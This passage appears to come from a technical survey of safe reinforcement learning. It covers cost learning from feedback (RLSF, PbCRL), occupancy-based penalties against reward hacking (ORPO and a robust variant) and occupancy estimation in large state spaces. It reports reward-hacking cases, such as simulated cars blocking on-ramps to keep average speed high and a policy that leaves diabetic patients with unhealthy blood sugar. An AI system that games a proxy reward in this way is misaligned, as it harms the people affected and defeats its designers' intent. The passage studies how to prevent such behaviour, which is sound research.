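The RLSF experiments covered 11 simulated robot tasks and three driving tasks. In seven of the robot tasks, RLSF reportedly reached roughly 80% or more of the return of the best run with known costs. In a task where a simple robot had to reach goals without exceeding a cost of 40, its return was 24.7 at a cost of 35.1, compared with 26.2 at a cost of 34.2 when the costs were known. In one comparison, selecting new kinds of runs took about 1,950 queries and did better than other ways of choosing runs did with 2,000. The learned costs also transferred to a robot with a different body, which had a somewhat lower return than with the true costs but stayed within the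 limit of 40.

The feedback came from a script with access to the true costs, so the tests do not show how well the method works when human feedback contains mistakes. In the driving tasks and the hardest robot tasks, the script labelled every state separately, which would be expensive with human labellers.

With learned costs, the people who label the runs decide which states count as unsafe. RLSF's threshold acts like a majority vote. If a randomly chosen evaluator labels each example, and 40% of evaluators consider a certain way of overtaking unsafe, the learned cost of overtaking that way is zero.

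### Comparing runs

Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, also use comparisons between runs. The evaluator says which of two runs is safer and whether each is acceptable. The standard Bradley–Terry model assumes that the probability of preferring run 1 is

1 / (1 + e^(C₁ − C₂)),

where C₁ and C₂ are the runs' total costs. A model trained this way can rank every run correctly and still underestimate the average cost, which is what the constraint limits. If nine runs cost 0 and one costs 30, the average is 3. A model that puts the bad run at 10 has the order right but gives an average of 1, so a limit of 2 appears to hold.

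Such cases are common because one accident often leads to others. The new method, PbCRL, therefore trains the model to put unsafe runs above the limit by a margin, called the dead zone. During policy training, it uses a few new labels to adjust the margin so that the predicted share of unsafe runs matches the labelled share.

The table gives return, then cost, for three robot navigation tasks.

| Task and cost limit | Known costs | PbCRL | RLSF | Bradley–Terry without a margin |
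|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, 20 | 23.5, 20.7 | 23.4, 18.5 | 5.8, 8.2 | 24.3, 27.0 |
| Push, 35 | 4.8, 36.2 | 3.2, 34.9 | 1.1, 20.1 | 4.1, 41.9 |
| Button, 40 | 9.0, 38.3 | 8.7, 37.5 | −2.0, 4.3 | 9.0, 50.8 |

PbCRL stayed within all three limits, but without the margin, the policies exceeded every one. RLSF's policies were so conservative that they lost most of the return. RLSF did much better on similar tasks in its own paper, where it had a label for every state, so the less detailed labels in this comparison probably explain part of the gap.

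Li and colleagues prove that the margin raises the estimated cost of unsafe runs, but not that the increase is the right size. On the Goal task, a margin of 0.1 was too small and one of 2 made the policy too cautious. They also assume that feedback contains no mistakes or inconsistencies. In a small test on a one-billion-parameter language model, PbCRL's answers won 82.1% of comparisons for harmlessness, compared with 76.5% for an earlier method that also learns a separate cost.

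These methods need separate judgements about safety and task performance, but *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) argues that real preferences are more often an unknown mixture of several aims. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) instead describes learning from demonstrations of safe behaviour when the rewards are visible but the costs are not.

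### Staying close to a trusted policy

A designer who already has an acceptable policy can keep the new policy's occupancy close to the existing one's instead of naming states. Laidlaw and colleagues use this approach against reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on the reward it was given (the proxy) but badly on the reward the designer intended. In a traffic simulation, for example, the proxy was average speed, and the controlled cars learned to block the on-ramps, which kept motorway traffic fast but left other drivers stuck.

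Average speed is a reasonable proxy under normal driving, when faster traffic means shorter journeys. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore require the proxy and the true reward to have a positive correlation r over the states and actions that the trusted policy visits. Elsewhere, the two rewards may differ by any amount. To measure how far a policy with occupancy x strays from the trusted policy's occupancy x₀, they use the chi-squared divergence:

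χ² = Σ x(s,a)² / x₀(s,a) − 1.

The χ² divergence is zero if the two tables are equal and infinite if the agent visits any state-action pair that the trusted policy never visits. If the trusted policy goes to L on 1% of trips, always going to L gives a χ² divergence of 99. The more common Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is only 4.6.

Let A be the increase in the average proxy reward over the trusted policy, in standard deviations of the proxy under that policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the true reward rises by at least

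(A − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r

of its own standard deviations. With r = 0.6 and A = 1, this guarantees an improvement if √χ² is below 1.25. Their algorithm, ORPO, maximises the scaled proxy return minus a multiple of √χ². Because χ² is convex in occupancy, a designer could also impose it as a limit in a convex program.

Most current methods penalise differences in action probabilities, but small changes in action can add up to large changes in state. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave only slightly less insulin than the trusted one left patients with blood sugar far outside the healthy range.

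The table gives the true reward in four environments, with the χ² version of both penalties. Higher is better.

| Environment | Trusted policy | Proxy, no penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.3 | −29.6 | −12.3 | −11.2 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
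| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The occupancy penalty beat both the trusted policy and the action penalty in every environment. These results are somewhat optimistic because they use the penalty weight that gave the best true reward, and a designer could not observe that reward.

In a fifth test, Laidlaw and colleagues trained a language model on human preferences. Each answer counts as a single step in this setting, so the two kinds of penalty are equivalent. Training with the χ² penalty scored 16.94 and training with the usual KL penalty scored 16.81, a smaller difference than the variation between the KL runs.

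This approach uses the trusted policy's visits as the standard. The penalty therefore does little to keep the new policy out of a bad state that the trusted policy often visits, and it discourages a safe short cut that the trusted policy has never used.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train against the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. In the same units, the smallest possible improvement is

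rA − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − A²).

This bound is never lower than the earlier one and is positive for exactly the same policies. Maximising it gave better worst-case results than ORPO in the tests, but the designer still has to guess r.

Liu and colleagues also found that ORPO's policies visited states that the trusted policy never visited, although the penalty there should be infinite. ORPO estimates the ratio of the two occupancies with a neural network. The original version trained that network too little, and more training greatly reduced these visits. Liu and colleagues prove that the average error in the ratio shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving it takes 16 times as many. That average covers only states that the trusted policy visits, so the proof doesn't bound the error in unfamiliar states, where it matters most.

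### When the table is too large

A robot with ten sensors, each with ten possible readings, has ten billion states. Kushwaha and colleagues consider the linear program practical for moderate numbers of states, far fewer than this.

The designer can check a limit on one group of states without the whole table, by running the policy many times and averaging the discounted share of time spent in the group. With 1,000 independent runs, the estimate is within about 0.03 of the true value 95% of the time, however many states there are. Rare hazards need more runs. If none of 1,000 runs enters a hazard, the designer can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 0.3% of runs do.

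Constraints on entropy, on distance from a target or on each state separately require an occupancy estimate for every state. Qin and colleagues smooth each visit over nearby states. If the smoothing is wider than a hazard, much of the time spent in the hazard is counted towards the safe states around it, so the estimate for the hazard is too low. They also report occasional violations early in training.

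Barakat, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Scalable General Utility Reinforcement Learning*, instead fit a probability distribution with a limited number of parameters, such as a neural network, to the states that the agent visits. The estimation error then depends on the number of parameters rather than the number of states. But if no distribution of the chosen form is close to the true occupancy, some error will remain however much data is collected. They also explain that occupancy is harder to learn than value because a state's occupancy depends on all the states that lead to it, while its value depends on the states that follow it, which the agent sees as it acts.

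Any error in the estimate carries over to the constraint. If the estimate of d(L) may be off by 0.02, the designer has to enforce a limit of 0.08 to be sure that d(L) is at most 0.1. The stricter limit lowers the return from 6.74 to 6.34.

Errors in the transition model can be worse because they accumulate. Suppose the model gives the wrong next state with probability at most ε per step. After t steps, a simulated run and a real one have parted with probability at most tε. Averaging over discounted time, the occupancy of any group of states is wrong by at most

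γε / (1 − γ).

At γ = 0.99, a model error of 0.1% per step can change an occupancy by 0.099, nearly the entire limit of 0.1. The change is smaller if the agent soon returns to familiar states. In the two-station example, if "go to R" leads to L 5% of the time and the model omits this, the actual d(L) is 0.119 instead of the planned 0.1.

The strongest recent guarantees for large problems assume that the transitions have a simple structure. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* studies episodes of fixed length in which the probability of each next state is

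P(s′|s,a) = φ(s,a)ᵀ M ψ(s′).

The designer supplies the features φ and ψ. The agent estimates the matrix M and the average features during its runs, and these estimates together give the occupancy of any state. With 20 features of each kind, M has 400 entries, regardless of the number of states.

The number of runs needed to come within ε of the best objective grows roughly as 1/ε⁴ if each round uses only new data. It grows as 1/ε² if the agent reuses old runs, apart from an error that depends on which policies the algorithm can represent. The result also holds for linear MDPs, in which the agent knows only the features of the current state and action. The guarantee requires the features to describe the transitions exactly. It also covers safety limits only as penalties in the objective, so a policy can be close to optimal and still exceed a limit.
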